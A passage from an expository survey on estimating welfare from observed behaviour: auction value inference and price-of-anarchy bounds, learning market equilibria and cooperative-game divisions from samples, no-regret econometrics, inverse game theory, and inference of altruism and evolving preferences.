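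Hoy, Nekipelov and Syrgkanis (2015), in *Efficiency Guarantees from Data*, give this slow rate as a reason to avoid inferring values. But it applies to the values themselves, and average welfare can be easier to estimate. Andreyanov and Franguridi (2021), in *Nonparametric inference on counterfactuals in first-price auctions*, show that when all bidders draw their values from the same distribution, the error in average welfare shrinks as T^(−1/2). With two such bidders and no minimum price, their formula simplifies to

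average welfare = 2 × highest possible bid − average winning bid

For the postcard, this is 2 × €0.50 − €0.33 = €0.67, which is the average of the higher of the two values. The formula no longer contains g. Other methods reach the faster rate by restricting the values. *Semiparametric Estimation of First-Price Auction Models* (Aryal, Gabrielli and Vuong, 2014) describes the distribution of values with a fixed set of parameters.

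A related shortcut is to predict the welfare of one auction format from bids in another. *A/B Testing of Auctions* (2016) covers auctions in which a bidder's chance of winning depends only on the rank of their bid, and everyone pays their bid even if they lose. If such an auction sells k items, its average revenue is k times the average of the (k + 1)th highest value. Revenue estimates for different k therefore give the average second-highest value, third-highest value and so on, and only the highest needs a separate estimate. *Mechanism Redesign* (2017) similarly predicts the revenue of a new auction as a weighted sum of sorted bids, without estimating g.

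### What the inference assumes

Inferring values from bids requires that bidders know how their rivals tend to bid and respond as well as they can. Each bid must also correspond to only one value, and the usual error guarantees require smooth distributions in which no range of values is extremely rare. *Estimation of Standard Auction Models* (2022) relaxes this requirement on the distributions by giving error guarantees that don't depend on them, even when the bidders differ from one another.

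The value inferred from a bid depends on the bidder's attitude to risk too. Suppose Ann dislikes the risk of losing the auction and her utility is the square root of her gain. She then bids more than half her value, and the correct formula is v = b + ½ × G(b)/g(b). Her bid of €0.40 means a value of €0.60, but an analyst who assumes she is risk-neutral would still infer €0.80.

Bidders may also have private information about what the item is worth or about each other. *Inference on Auctions with Weak Assumptions on Information* (2017) allows for any such information and computes the highest and lowest welfare that fit the observed bids. The same single linear programme can also give bounds for a new auction format. The analyst gets a range instead of one number but doesn't have to assume what the bidders knew.

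### The price of anarchy

Hoy and colleagues look for a lower bound on the share of the best possible welfare that an auction achieves. They start from the *price of anarchy*, the worst-case ratio of the best possible welfare to the welfare at equilibrium, across all distributions of values and all equilibria. Distortion is a similar ratio, but it measures the loss from limited information about preferences rather than from bidders pursuing their own interests.

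A first-price auction can lose welfare when bidders' values have different distributions. In an example from Jin and Lu, an item is always worth €1 to Alice, while its value to Bob is equally likely to be anything from €0 to €1. In one equilibrium, Alice bids at random between €0.50 and €0.75. When Bob's value is €0.75, he bids about €0.67 and wins about 55% of the time, although Alice values the item more.

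*The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (2016) proves that every equilibrium of a first-price auction achieves at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible welfare. This guarantee doesn't depend on the observed bids, so Hoy and colleagues define a *distributional price of anarchy*, which takes the worst case only over the values and equilibria that would produce the observed distribution of bids. That worst case is hard to compute directly because the equilibria of even simple auctions can be very complicated, so they bound it using two averages.

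### A guarantee from two averages

We first average the highest rival bid separately for each bidder. μ is the largest of these averages divided by the average winning bid. For the postcard, the average rival bid is €0.25 and the average winning bid is €0.33, so μ is 0.75.

The proof adapts an argument from *Price of Anarchy for Auction Revenue* (2014). If Ann's rivals usually bid low, she can expect a good gain, and if they usually bid high, the seller collects a lot. Welfare is the bidders' gains plus the seller's revenue, so it can't be very low in either case.

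To make this precise, let u be Ann's expected gain at equilibrium when her value is v, and let h be the average of the highest rival bid. Imagine that she replaces her usual bid with a random bid z between 0 and v(1 − e^(−μ)), with probability density

1/(μ(v − z))

If she wins, she gains v − z, which cancels the same factor in the density. Her expected gain from the random bid is therefore

(1/μ) ∫ G(z) dz, from 0 to v(1 − e^(−μ))

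The integral of 1 − G(z) over all bids equals h, the average highest rival bid. So the integral of G(z) above is at least the length of its range minus h, and the random bid gains Ann at least

(v(1 − e^(−μ)) − h)/μ

At equilibrium she can't do better by switching to the random bid, so u is at least this large. Rearranging gives

u + h/μ ≥ v × (1 − e^(−μ))/μ

The same inequality holds for every bidder. In each auction, apply it to the bidder with the highest value, so that v is the best possible welfare. This bidder's u is no more than the expected gains of all bidders together, since nobody expects a loss at equilibrium. The definition of μ ensures that h/μ is no more than the average winning bid, which is the seller's average revenue. Averaging over auctions gives

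bidders' gains + revenue ≥ (1 − e^(−μ))/μ × best possible welfare

The left side is the welfare of the auction. The price of anarchy for these bids is therefore at most μ/(1 − e^(−μ)). (Several inequalities in the main text of *Efficiency Guarantees from Data* leave out a factor of 1/μ, but the proof in the appendix includes it.)

The analyst only has to estimate μ, which is a ratio of two averages of observed bids. The error in an average of T independent observations shrinks as T^(−1/2), so halving it takes four times as many auctions. With 10,000 postcard auctions, the typical error in μ is about 0.003, and the error in the guaranteed share is about a tenth of a percentage point. The analyst doesn't have to choose a window or assume that the distributions are smooth.

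Small bidding mistakes also weaken the welfare guarantee only slightly when there are few bidders. If neither Ann nor Bob could gain more than €0.01 on average by bidding differently, the guaranteed welfare falls by at most €0.02. These losses can add up across bidders, so with 100 bidders it could fall by up to €1. The method still assumes that values are independent and that bidders are risk-neutral and bid close to equilibrium, which may not be true of bidders who are still learning how to bid.

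### An efficient auction with a 70% guarantee

For the postcard, the formula guarantees

(1 − e^(−0.75))/0.75 = 0.70

or about 70% of the best possible welfare. In fact the auction achieves all of it, because Ann and Bob both bid half their value and the person with the higher value always wins. Value inference would show this, since doubling each bid gives the value behind it. The direct bound only tells the analyst that the auction loses at most 30%, and observing more auctions won't improve it.

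Jin and Lu prove that an equilibrium distribution of bids determines both the distribution of values and the bidders' strategies. The bids therefore contain the missing information, and the distributional price of anarchy for the postcard is exactly 1. The welfare bound is looser because its proof compares equilibrium behaviour with only one alternative, the random bid, and so uses only part of the information in the bids.

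For a single-item first-price auction, this formula never gives a guarantee above 79%. At least one of any two bidders loses, and the highest rival bid that bidder faces is the winning bid. The two bidders' average highest rival bids therefore add up to at least the average winning bid, so μ is at least 0.5, where the formula gives 79%. μ is also at most 1, where the formula gives the general 63% guarantee.

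Jin and Lu have since proved that, when bidders' values are independent, every equilibrium of a first-price auction of one item achieves at least 1 − 1/e², or about 86.5%, of the optimal welfare, and that no higher guarantee is possible. Their worst case has one bidder with a high value and many weaker bidders, each of whom rarely wins. For an analyst who accepts that values are independent and bidders are in equilibrium, Jin and Lu's guarantee for this auction, which needs no bid data, is better than any that Hoy and colleagues' formula can give with unlimited data. The formula is still useful for auctions where the worst-case guarantee is weak or doesn't exist.

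### Bids for search advertisements

Search engines sell advertising slots in auctions of this kind. In the *generalised second-price auction*, advertisers bid an amount per click, and the search engine ranks them by their bid multiplied by a score. Each advertiser pays, per click, the lowest bid that would have kept its slot. If any bid between €1.00 and €1.40 wins an advertiser the same slot at the same price, a bid of €1.20 may be weak evidence of the advertiser's exact value per click.

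Hoy and colleagues extend the proof by replacing the highest rival bid with a price per click. For each advertiser, they find the lowest average price at which it could have obtained each level of clicks, and average that price over all levels. They then calculate the highest total value any assignment of slots could have if each advertiser's clicks were worth this average price. Dividing that total by the search engine's revenue gives μ, and the formula for the guarantee stays the same. The error still shrinks roughly as T^(−1/2), provided an advertiser's payment doesn't jump when its clicks change slightly.

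They applied the method to a week of auctions for 11 search phrases on Bing. They reran the week's auctions with every alternative bid in whole cents to see what each advertiser could have obtained.

| Search phrases | μ | Guaranteed share of best welfare |
|---|---|---|
| Nine phrases | 0.38 to 0.51 | 78% to 83% |
| One phrase | 1.56 | 51% |
| One phrase | 2.97 | 32% |

Hoy and colleagues describe the average guarantee as approximately 80%. That matches the average for the nine better phrases, but the average over all 11 is 73%. These guarantees are still much stronger than those from theory alone. Because Bing's scores differed from its estimates of how likely people were to click on each advertisement, the worst-case theorems guarantee nothing here. They would have guaranteed about 34% if the scores had matched the estimates.

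The low figures for two phrases don't show that those auctions wasted a lot of welfare. The bound for the postcard auction was only 70% even though that auction was fully efficient, so a figure of 32% could come from a bad auction or from a loose bound. Welfare here includes only the advertisers and the search engine, not the people who see the advertisements.

### Learning a market outcome directly

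Markets with many goods offer a similar choice between learning what everyone wants and finding an outcome directly. *The Price is (Probably) Right* (Viswanathan, Lev and colleagues, 2020) studies people with fixed budgets who buy indivisible goods. An outcome is a price for each good and a list of who gets what. At a market equilibrium, everyone has the best bundle they can afford.

Both methods use a random sample of bundles and each person's value for each sampled bundle. *Indirect learning* estimates everyone's values from these data, then computes an equilibrium for the estimates. *Direct learning* looks for an outcome that fits the data, meaning that nobody could afford a sampled bundle they would prefer to their own. Direct learning still uses individual data, and the only step it avoids is estimating each person's values for the unsampled bundles.

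Suppose Ruth has €2 and Omar has €1 to spend on a novel, an atlas and a mug. Each of them gets the value of the best item they own and nothing extra for the others. The data only ever contain two bundles:

| | Novel and atlas | Mug |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 5 | 3 |
| Omar | 4 | 2 |

The data don't show which book Ruth or Omar likes. Viswanathan and colleagues' indirect method estimates that both books are worth 5 to Ruth and 4 to Omar. It gives Ruth the novel for €2 and Omar the atlas for €1, along with the mug for free. But if Ruth only likes the atlas, the novel is worth nothing to her and she would rather have the free mug. The mug makes up half of the data, so this outcome fails on half of all bundles, and more data of the same kind won't help.

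Direct learning gives Ruth both books and Omar the mug, for a total value of 7 whichever books they like. The outcome of indirect learning is worth 9, 7, 4 or 2, depending on who likes which book. If those four cases are equally likely, its average value is 5.5.

*A Learning Framework for Distribution-Based Game-Theoretic Solution Concepts* (2019) provides the theorem behind the direct method. With k goods, an outcome that fits all the sampled bundles will, with probability at least 1 − δ, fail on less than a fraction ε of new bundles from the same source if the number of samples is of the order of

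(1/ε) × (k log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))

Ignoring constants, 30 goods with ε and δ both at 5% require about 1,900 bundles. This holds even for kinds of preferences that nobody can learn efficiently from random bundles.

An outcome can fit the data perfectly and still have low welfare. If every good has an infinite price, for example, nobody can afford anything they would prefer, so the outcome fits but is useless. Viswanathan and colleagues therefore compare the outcome's welfare with that of the best equilibrium. When everyone's favourite good is worth exactly their budget, their method for people who want one item guarantees 1/n or 1/k of the best equilibrium's welfare, whichever is larger, for n people and k goods. Giving everything to the richest person achieves the same share, but they prove that no method can guarantee more in general. If goods appear in the samples independently and people's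 tastes differ enough, direct learning is likely to find the best equilibrium when there are many goods. For 50 people and 30 goods, however, that theorem requires 2.25 million sampled bundles.

Their experiments used film ratings from the website MovieLens, with users as buyers and films as goods. They drew up to 5,120 bundles and repeated each test 100 times. In some tests each person could watch only one film, and in others any number.

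| Films per person | People and films | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| One | 50 people, 30 films | Indirect learning higher with few samples, direct learning usually higher or faster to improve with more |
| One | 30 people, 50 films | Both reach the best equilibrium, direct learning often slightly sooner |
| One | 40 people, 40 films | Indirect learning higher |
| Any number | All three sizes | With many samples, direct learning achieves over 60% of the welfare of indirect learning |

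When there were as many films as people, the best plan was to give each person one film. Indirect learning did this even when its estimate of someone's favorite film was uncertain. Direct learning gave some people several films, so that at least one would be good, and left others with none. When there were more films than people, giving some people extra films deprived nobody. When there were more people than films, direct learning sometimes achieved higher welfare than the best equilibrium by giving films to people with smaller budgets while some with larger budgets got nothing.

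When people could watch any number of films, the indirect method had an advantage because it could divide a film between several people. The direct method had to keep films whole, and it withdrew some from sale so that nobody could afford a sampled bundle they preferred. These withdrawals seem to account for most of its loss. In a further test, each extra film was worth less because some films clashed in the schedule. Viswanathan and colleagues knew of no efficient way to compute an equilibrium there, even from known values, so they had no indirect method to compare with. Direct learning looks most useful in cases like this, where it is difficult both to learn the values and to use them.

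### Dividing pay without knowing what every team could earn

The same idea applies to dividing money. In a *cooperative game*, each group of players could earn some amount by working on its own. A division of the total is stable if every group gets at least as much as it could earn alone, because no group then has a reason to leave. Economists call the set of stable divisions the *core*. To check whether a division is stable, a manager with 30 employees would have to know how much each of more than a billion possible teams could earn.

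Balcan, Procaccia and Zick (2015), in *Learning Cooperative Games*, show that an employer can decide how to divide pay using only a random sample of teams. She looks for the division with the lowest total pay that gives every sampled team at least what it could earn. This is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly. With enough samples, the division is likely to satisfy all but a small fraction of new teams drawn in the same way. *A Learning Framework for Distribution-Based Game-Theoretic Solution Concepts* implies that the number of samples needs to grow only roughly in proportion to the number of employees.

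Suppose Ann, Bob and Ines earn €9,000 together. The manager has seen that Ann and Bob could earn €6,000 without Ines, and that Bob and Ines could earn €4,000 without Ann. Paying Ann €2,000, Bob €4,000 and Ines nothing gives each pair what it could earn on its own, and €6,000 is the lowest total that does so. The manager can share out the other €3,000 however she likes.

She has to minimise the total because she could otherwise satisfy every team by promising each employee the entire €9,000. The sample contains only some of the teams, so satisfying those can't cost more than satisfying every team. If €9,000 is enough for a fully stable division, it is therefore also enough for the division she finds.

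Balcan, Procaccia and Zick prove that this works for every cooperative game, including games that nobody can learn efficiently. Suppose each team either succeeds or fails, and adding members never turns a success into a failure. Learning which teams succeed can take exponentially many samples in the number of players, but finding a division that is probably stable does not. *PAC learning and stabilizing Hedonic Games* (2023) applies the idea to people who care about which group they belong to. A stable grouping can be efficiently learnable even if their preferences aren't, as long as an algorithm can quickly find a grouping that no sampled group would want to leave.

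The guarantee covers only the kinds of teams that have formed before. If Ann and Ines have never worked as a pair, the manager won't notice that they could earn €5,000 together, and the €2,000 they are sure to get might not keep them from leaving. Stability is also a much weaker goal than welfare. Bob could receive the remaining €3,000 without giving either observed pair a reason to leave, but Ines would get nothing.

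## Modelling the welfare function or modelling how the agents learn

Suppose a city wants to know whether a congestion charge would make its residents better off. It could fit a welfare function to outcomes and use it to score any combination of traffic, noise and cost. It could also model how drivers change their routes in response to delays and prices, infer from those changes what each driver wants, and work out where traffic would settle under the charge.

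A welfare function ranks outcomes but doesn't predict which one a new rule will produce. A model of how agents adjust to the rule can be used to predict the outcome and estimate the agents' utilities, but someone still has to combine those utilities into welfare. When a council chooses between two park plans, it picks the outcome directly, so a welfare function is enough. When it sets a congestion charge, it chooses only the rule, and the outcome depends on how drivers adjust.

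### Why equilibrium is a strong assumption

Economists usually predict what people will do under a rule by assuming equilibrium. The auction methods that infer values from bids make this assumption, and so does the welfare bound of Hoy and colleagues. Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015), in *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, give reasons to doubt it for search advertising. Advertisers may lack the ability or the information to compute their best bid. If there are several equilibria, the analyst has to guess which one the advertisers are playing. The market also keeps changing, because advertisers launch new campaigns every day and the search engine runs experiments.

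They replace equilibrium with *no-regret learning*. An advertiser's regret is the extra average payoff it would have earned from the best single bid, chosen in hindsight and used in every round. Its regret is at most ε if, for every fixed bid b′,

average payoff from the actual bids ≥ average payoff from always bidding b′ − ε

Simple procedures achieve this. In one, a bidder chooses at random among possible bids, in proportion to a weight on each. After each round, the bidder multiplies each bid's weight by e raised to η times the payoff that bid would have earned. With a suitable learning rate η, regret shrinks roughly as 1/√T over T rounds, whatever the rivals do. The bidder doesn't need to know anyone else's values or predict their bids.

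If everyone's strategy stays the same and nobody has any regret, they are at equilibrium. But people can also have low regret while their bids keep changing, so assuming low regret allows for many bidding histories that equilibrium rules out.

### Values that fit a bidding history

To find which values fit an advertiser's history, Nekipelov and colleagues rerun past auctions with different bids. Suppose the results for one advertiser are:

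| | Clicks per hour | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Actual bids | 10 | €8 |
| Always a lower bid | 6 | €4 |
| Always a higher bid | 14 | €14 |

The higher bid would have brought 4 more clicks for €6 more. If the advertiser has no regret, those clicks can't have been worth more than €6, so its value per click is at most €1.50. The lower bid would have saved €4 and lost 4 clicks, so the value is at least €1. In general, each alternative bid gives the inequality

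v × extra clicks ≤ extra cost + ε

where v is the value per click. Allowing €1 an hour of regret widens the range to between €0.75 and €1.75.

The *rationalisable set*, as Nekipelov and colleagues call it, contains all the pairs (v, ε) that satisfy these inequalities. It is convex because every inequality is linear in v and ε. For any level of regret, the analyst finds the range of values by taking the tightest upper and lower limits over all alternative bids. The analyst doesn't need to solve for an equilibrium or know which learning procedure the advertiser uses.

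Some histories don't fit any value without regret. Suppose a second advertiser faces these figures:

| | Clicks per hour | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Actual bids | 10 | €10 |
| Always a lower bid | 6 | €4 |
| Always a higher bid | 14 | €12 |

With no regret, its value would have to be both at least €1.50 and at most €0.50, which is impossible. The smallest regret that fits is €2 an hour, at a value of €1, so an analyst minimising regret in euros would pick €1.

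Nekipelov and colleagues instead minimise regret as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned, which makes it easier to compare advertisements. The two criteria can rank possible values differently. At a value of €1, the second advertiser gains nothing from its actual bids when it could have gained €2, so its regret is €2 and its relative regret is 100%. At €2, it gains €10 when it could have gained €16, so its regret is €6 and its relative regret is 38%. Minimising relative regret therefore favours the higher value here, although the regret in euros is three times as large.

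Dropping the equilibrium assumption slows learning only slightly. Under weak smoothness assumptions, the error in the estimated set shrinks as (log N / N)^(1/3) with N sampled auctions, compared with N^(−1/3) for an earlier method that assumes equilibrium. With a million auctions, the error is about 2.4 times as large, ignoring constants. But the set itself can be wide, and sampling more auctions locates its edges more precisely without narrowing it.

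Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to a week of data from nine Bing advertising accounts that changed their bids often, up to several times an hour. In each account, the bids on about 30% of the listings (combinations of an advertisement and a search keyword) were consistent with some value and almost no regret. For the rest, the lowest relative regret was spread roughly evenly between 0% and 40%. Advertisers typically bid about 60% of their estimated value. Nekipelov and colleagues interpret high regret as a sign that an advertiser was still learning. High regret could also mean that the advertiser's value changed during the week or that the advertiser wanted something other than profit from clicks. The data contain no true values to check against.

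### A test with known values

Nisan and Noti (2018), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics*, could test the method on their data because they had assigned the values themselves. Their 120 participants played in groups of five. Each group took part in one auction a second for 25 minutes, bidding for five advertising positions whose chances of a click ranged from 2% to 38%. The participants' values per click were 21, 27, 33, 39 and 45 coins, and they could change their bids at any time.

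Half the groups played the generalised second-price auction that search engines use. The other half played a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction, which charges each advertiser for the value the other advertisers lose because it takes part, so bidding one's true value is always best. In half the groups of each kind, participants knew their value, and in the rest they had to work it out from their payoffs.

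The bids never settled, and participants changed them more and more often as the session went on, even in groups where they knew their value and did best by bidding it. The auctions still reached around 90% to 95% of the best possible welfare by the end, so looking for an equilibrium would have misled an analyst who wanted to know only whether the auction worked well.

Nisan and Noti estimated each participant's value from the second half of the session, by finding the value that gave the lowest regret. They compared this with methods that assume equilibrium:

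| Auction | Method | Typical error in a value |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | Lowest regret | 23.4% |
| Vickrey–Clarke–Groves | Average bid | 23.4% |
| Generalised second-price | Lowest regret | 25.5% |
| Generalised second-price | Best response to rivals' bids | 28.9% |
| Generalised second-price | Equilibrium with Vickrey–Clarke–Groves prices | 30.6% |

Only the difference between the lowest-regret method and the last method in the table was statistically significant. The experiment therefore supports using the weaker assumption, but doesn't show that it gives much better estimates. The main practical advantage of the weaker assumption is that the same procedure works for both auctions.

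Regret depended strongly on the assigned value. Participants with the highest value lost less than 6% of what the best fixed bid would have earned, while those with the lowest value lost more than 50%. The experimenters assigned values at random, so the participants' education or wealth can't explain this difference. The low-value participants kept bidding too much, apparently because bidding sensibly meant coming last. In the generalised second-price auction, the lowest-regret method overestimated the lowest value by 37% on average.

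Such an error hardly affects the sum of utilities. If the best positions go to the participants with the highest values, the total value is 38.4 coins per auction, of which the lowest-value participant contributes only 0.42. Overestimating that participant's value by 37% raises the total by 0.4%. The same error would raise an estimate of the minimum, or of the product of the five gross values, by 37%.

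Nisan and Noti also estimated each participant's value by averaging all the possible values, giving more weight to values with lower regret. This method significantly improved the estimates and needs only the observed bids.

### Utilities from observed games

In *inverse game theory*, an analyst observes people whose choices affect one another and looks for utility functions that explain their behaviour. Auctions are a convenient case because a single number describes each bidder.

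Volodymyr Kuleshov and Okke Schrijvers showed in 2015 that this can be computationally easy. They assume that the players are at a *correlated equilibrium*, in which some shared signal recommends an action to each player and nobody gains by ignoring it. Traffic lights are an example. For every recommended action a and alternative a′, the analyst writes down

sum over the others' actions of P(a, others) × (u(a, others) − u(a′, others)) ≥ 0

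The probabilities P come from the data, so the condition is linear in the unknown utilities. If a few parameters describe the utilities, a polynomial-time algorithm can find parameter values that fit the data. For example, 30 drivers choosing between two roads have about a billion combinations of choices, but each driver's delay may depend only on how many others take the same road. If the analyst also has to find out who affects whom, the problem is NP-hard in general.

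*Algorithmic Collusion and the Complexity of Information-Value-Free Equilibria* (2026) notes that online learning procedures can reach a correlated equilibrium efficiently, even in games with many players. This makes it easier to justify assuming that agents play one.

*Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (Goktas, Greenwald and colleagues, 2024) extends the fast methods to Nash equilibrium, in which players act independently, and to games that unfold over time. Its algorithm alternates between adjusting the parameters of the players' payoffs to make the observed behaviour look more sensible and searching for changes of action that would have gained the players more. When the payoffs are suitably simple functions of the parameters, the algorithm converges in polynomial time, even though computing an equilibrium from known payoffs can be intractable. Polynomial time can still be slow. For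 games that unfold over time, the bound on the number of steps grows as 1/ε^10, where ε is the error, so halving the error multiplies the bound by about a thousand.

Goktas and colleagues look for payoffs and an equilibrium that together reproduce the data. They don't claim to recover the true payoffs, which they say is generally impossible. Their method predicted Spanish electricity prices better than ARIMA, a standard method for forecasting time series. But payoffs that predict behaviour well can still be useless for measuring welfare.

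### What a player's choices leave out

Suppose Bob plays the drums on some evenings, and Ann decides each evening whether to stay in or go out. Her choices show how much she prefers staying in to going out, with and without the drums. They don't show how much she minds that Bob plays at all. For any function f of Bob's action b, the utilities

u(a, b) and u(a, b) + f(b)

lead Ann to make the same choice a in every situation, because f(b) is the same whatever she does. If f is −100 when Bob plays, the drumming may be terrible for the group, but the record of who did what would look exactly the same.

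The sum, the product and the minimum can all depend on f, so a model that explains everyone's behaviour perfectly may fail to identify welfare under any of them. Asking Ann to compare a quiet evening at home with a noisy one gives information about f that her own choices don't. This is a strong reason to learn about welfare from comparisons of whole outcomes when people affect each other.

Ann's behaviour can reveal f if she can influence Bob, for instance by paying him to stop. In *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Freihaut and Ramponi study games where actions affect later situations. They show that if a player's reward is a sum of separate terms, one for each player's action, observing play in two sufficiently different environments can identify that reward up to a constant. If the reward instead depends on how the actions combine, the data generally identify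 only the average reward for each of Ann's actions, given how Bob behaves.

We can infer even less about rewards from a single equilibrium. Suppose Ann and Bob both cook every evening. Cooking is actually worth 2 to each of them if both cook and 1 if only one does, while ordering in is worth 0. The record includes only evenings when both cook, so it also fits a game in which ordering in together is worth 3 to each. A system that inferred those rewards could recommend that both order in. Each would then get 0 and could gain 1 by cooking instead.

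Freihaut and Ramponi prove that such a mistake can make a player forgo a gain of order 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each period relative to the one before. At γ = 0.99, that is about a hundred times the loss in one period. Observing more evenings wouldn't help, because Ann and Bob never do anything else.

Their remedy is to assume a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which people choose better actions more often but sometimes choose the others. Under the form of noise they assume, the equilibrium is unique, and the data eventually include every combination of actions. The number of samples that they prove sufficient is, ignoring logarithms, of the order of

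γ²R² × S × A × B / ((1 − γ)⁴ ε² Δ⁴)

Here R is the largest possible reward, S is the number of situations, A and B are the numbers of actions open to the two players, ε is the acceptable error and Δ is the probability of the rarest action. If Δ falls from 10% to 1%, the bound grows by a factor of 10,000. The number of possible combinations of actions also grows exponentially with the number of players, so ten players with five actions each have almost ten million combinations.

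### Watching agents before they settle

An analyst can sometimes learn more from people who are still learning. Suppose Ann uses the weighting procedure described for bidders. After an evening when Bob cooks, her odds of cooking rise by a factor of e^(2η), because cooking was worth 2 more to her than ordering in. After an evening when he orders in, they rise by e^η, because cooking was worth 1 more. The analyst can therefore learn how much more cooking is worth to Ann than ordering in, both when Bob cooks and when he orders in, which is impossible once they both always cook.

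In 2019 Alexis Jacq and colleagues used this idea for a single agent, recovering its reward function from a series of improving policies. The method needs a correct model of how the agent improves. In Ann's case, the changes in her odds depend only on the product of η and the difference in reward, so a slow learner with strong preferences looks like a fast learner with mild ones. The analyst must also estimate Ann's probabilities while they are changing, from only one choice per evening. Since adding f(b) changes the reward of all her actions equally, her learning doesn't reveal how much she minds the drums either.

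### How much people care about each other

People may also act for someone else's benefit. If a chef passes an onion to a colleague, she may enjoy passing onions or she may want to help. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, separate the two by assuming that each person maximises

own reward + λ × average reward of the others in the group

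A person with λ = 0 is selfish, one with λ = 1 gives the others' average reward the same weight as her own, and one with a negative λ wants the others to do badly.

Observing one group generally isn't enough to separate λ from a person's own rewards. If the chef stops passing onions when she works with someone who has no use for them, she was probably passing them to help. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that observing each person in two groups identifies λ exactly, and each person's own rewards up to a constant, if their behaviour differs enough between the two. For groups of n, a total of n + 1 people is enough.

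The result assumes that people know each other's rewards and care equally about everyone they work with. It also assumes that everyone's choices are equally noisy, which gives their rewards a common unit, as in the Bradley–Terry model. Without a common unit, λ would have no definite value, because doubling the scale of the colleague's reward would halve λ.

Villin and Dimitrakakis tested their method in a simulated kitchen where two of three chefs work each shift. The chefs were all slightly hostile, with λ between −0.25 and 0. With the same total amount of data, the error in λ was 0.008 when the method used all three pairs and 0.076 when it used one pair, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. They then built artificial partners with different levels of altruism from the inferred rewards. The partners behaved much as they would have with the true rewards, although the method had never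 observed a helpful chef. With an earlier method, making the partner more altruistic didn't help the chef and sometimes made things worse. The simulated chefs followed the assumed form of altruism exactly, so the test doesn't show how well that form describes people.

Separating people's own rewards from what they maximise matters for welfare because adding up what they maximise can count someone's reward more than once. Suppose Ann's own reward is 4, Bob's is 6, and Ann gives Bob's reward a weight of λ = 0.5. She then maximises 7 and he maximises 6. The total of 13 counts Bob's reward one and a half times, while their own rewards add up to 10. An analyst who knows λ can decide whether Ann's concern for Bob should count towards welfare.

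### When the rules change

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas argued that relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. His argument applies to any welfare estimate that depends on how people behaved under the old rules.

In the postcard auction, for example, Ann and Bob each bid half their value when the winner pays their own bid, so the rule "welfare is twice the winning bid" fits every past auction perfectly. If the seller switches to an auction in which the winner pays the second-highest bid, they do best to bid their full value, and the average winning bid rises from €0.33 to €0.67. Average welfare stays at €0.67, but the old rule now puts it at €1.33, even though neither of them ever values the postcard at more than €1.

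An analyst who had inferred Ann's and Bob's values and modelled how they choose their bids would have predicted this. But that prediction also depends on how quickly they adjust. If Ann starts bidding her full value while Bob still bids half of his, she sometimes wins when he values the postcard more, and average welfare is about €0.63 until he bids his full value too.

Lucas's critique applies less to a welfare function whose inputs are outcomes. For example, a congestion charge needn't change the trade-offs residents have reported between noise and travel time. The function can still fail if the charge leads to outcomes unlike any in the data, or if people's tastes change. Even if the function is accurate, the city needs to know what outcome the charge will produce before it can use the function to evaluate the charge.

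The prediction can depend on details of learning that have nothing to do with anyone's utility. Suppose 30% of a town's commuters have no car and take the bus, while the other 70% drive. If more than 40% of commuters took the bus, it would run often enough to be better than driving for everyone. The town makes the bus free for ten weeks, which makes it better than driving during that time. Each week, some fraction of the remaining drivers switches:

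| Drivers who switch each week | Commuters on the bus after ten weeks | What happens when fares return |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 36.7% | Those who switched go back to driving |
| 2% | 42.8% | The remaining drivers switch too |

The commuters' utilities are the same in both cases, and both final outcomes are equilibria in which commuters could have low regret in the long run. An analyst who assumes only no-regret learning can therefore narrow down people's values from their past behaviour, but often can't predict which outcome will follow a change of rules. To predict that, the analyst needs a specific learning rule and evidence that people will still follow it after the change.

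Assuming that agents are no-regret learners can still guarantee some level of welfare without predicting the outcome. Nekipelov and colleagues cite a proof that any no-regret outcome of the generalised second-price auction achieves at least 30% of the best possible welfare on average. This bound is too weak to help choose between two reasonable auctions, but it holds whichever no-regret learning procedure the bidders use.

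### People who are still finding out what they like

People may have to learn what they like as well as how to get it. In 2019 Lawrence Chan and colleagues studied this with the *assistive multi-armed bandit*. In a multi-armed bandit problem, someone repeatedly chooses between options with unknown average rewards. In the assistive version, an assistant sees the person's choices but not the rewards, and tries to make better choices on the person's behalf.

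Suppose Ines enjoys a café's soup 80% of the time and its curry 50% of the time, but doesn't know this yet. If she orders the same dish again after a meal she enjoyed and switches after one she didn't, she has soup on about 71% of days. Each choice shows whether she enjoyed the previous meal, but an observer who used the Bradley–Terry model would conclude that she moderately prefers soup and chooses somewhat carelessly. An assistant who knows her rule can count how often she switches after each dish, recover the 80% and the 50%, and order soup for her every day.

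Now suppose Ines instead tries each dish ten times and then always orders the one she enjoyed more often. She picks soup with a probability of about 92%. On her own, she does better in the long run with this rule, but an assistant can't improve on it, because her final choice is all that her orders reveal about her meals:

| Ines's rule | Meals enjoyed alone | Meals enjoyed with an assistant |
|---|---|---|
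| Switch after a bad meal | 71% | 80% |
| Try each ten times, then settle | 78% | 78% |

Chan and colleagues prove that a person who does better than others alone can do worse than them with an assistant. How much the assistant can learn depends on how much of the person's experience shows up in her choices. The assistant also has to know the rule she uses to choose. If Ines switches dishes because she likes variety, an assistant that takes every switch as a sign she disliked the last dish will misjudge both dishes.

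Pooling many people's choices doesn't remove errors that they share, such as when everyone underestimates a new kind of park because nobody has tried it. Asking people after they have used the park would avoid this without a model of how they learn, as long as their reports are accurate. This works for a trial that the town can reverse, but it is much less useful for a decision like building a motorway, where people find out what they think too late to change it.

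### Learning welfare and designing the agents' utilities

When the agents are machines, a designer can learn the welfare function and then choose what each agent should maximise. *Preference-Based Distributed Welfare Maximization* (Bergerault, Maddux and colleagues, ICML 2026) combines the two approaches in this way. Its algorithm alternates between learning the welfare function from comparisons and letting the agents improve their actions by no-regret learning. Because the agents learn independently, the algorithm avoids searching through every combination of actions, a number that grows exponentially with the number of agents. The case study places shared vehicles in different parts of a city.

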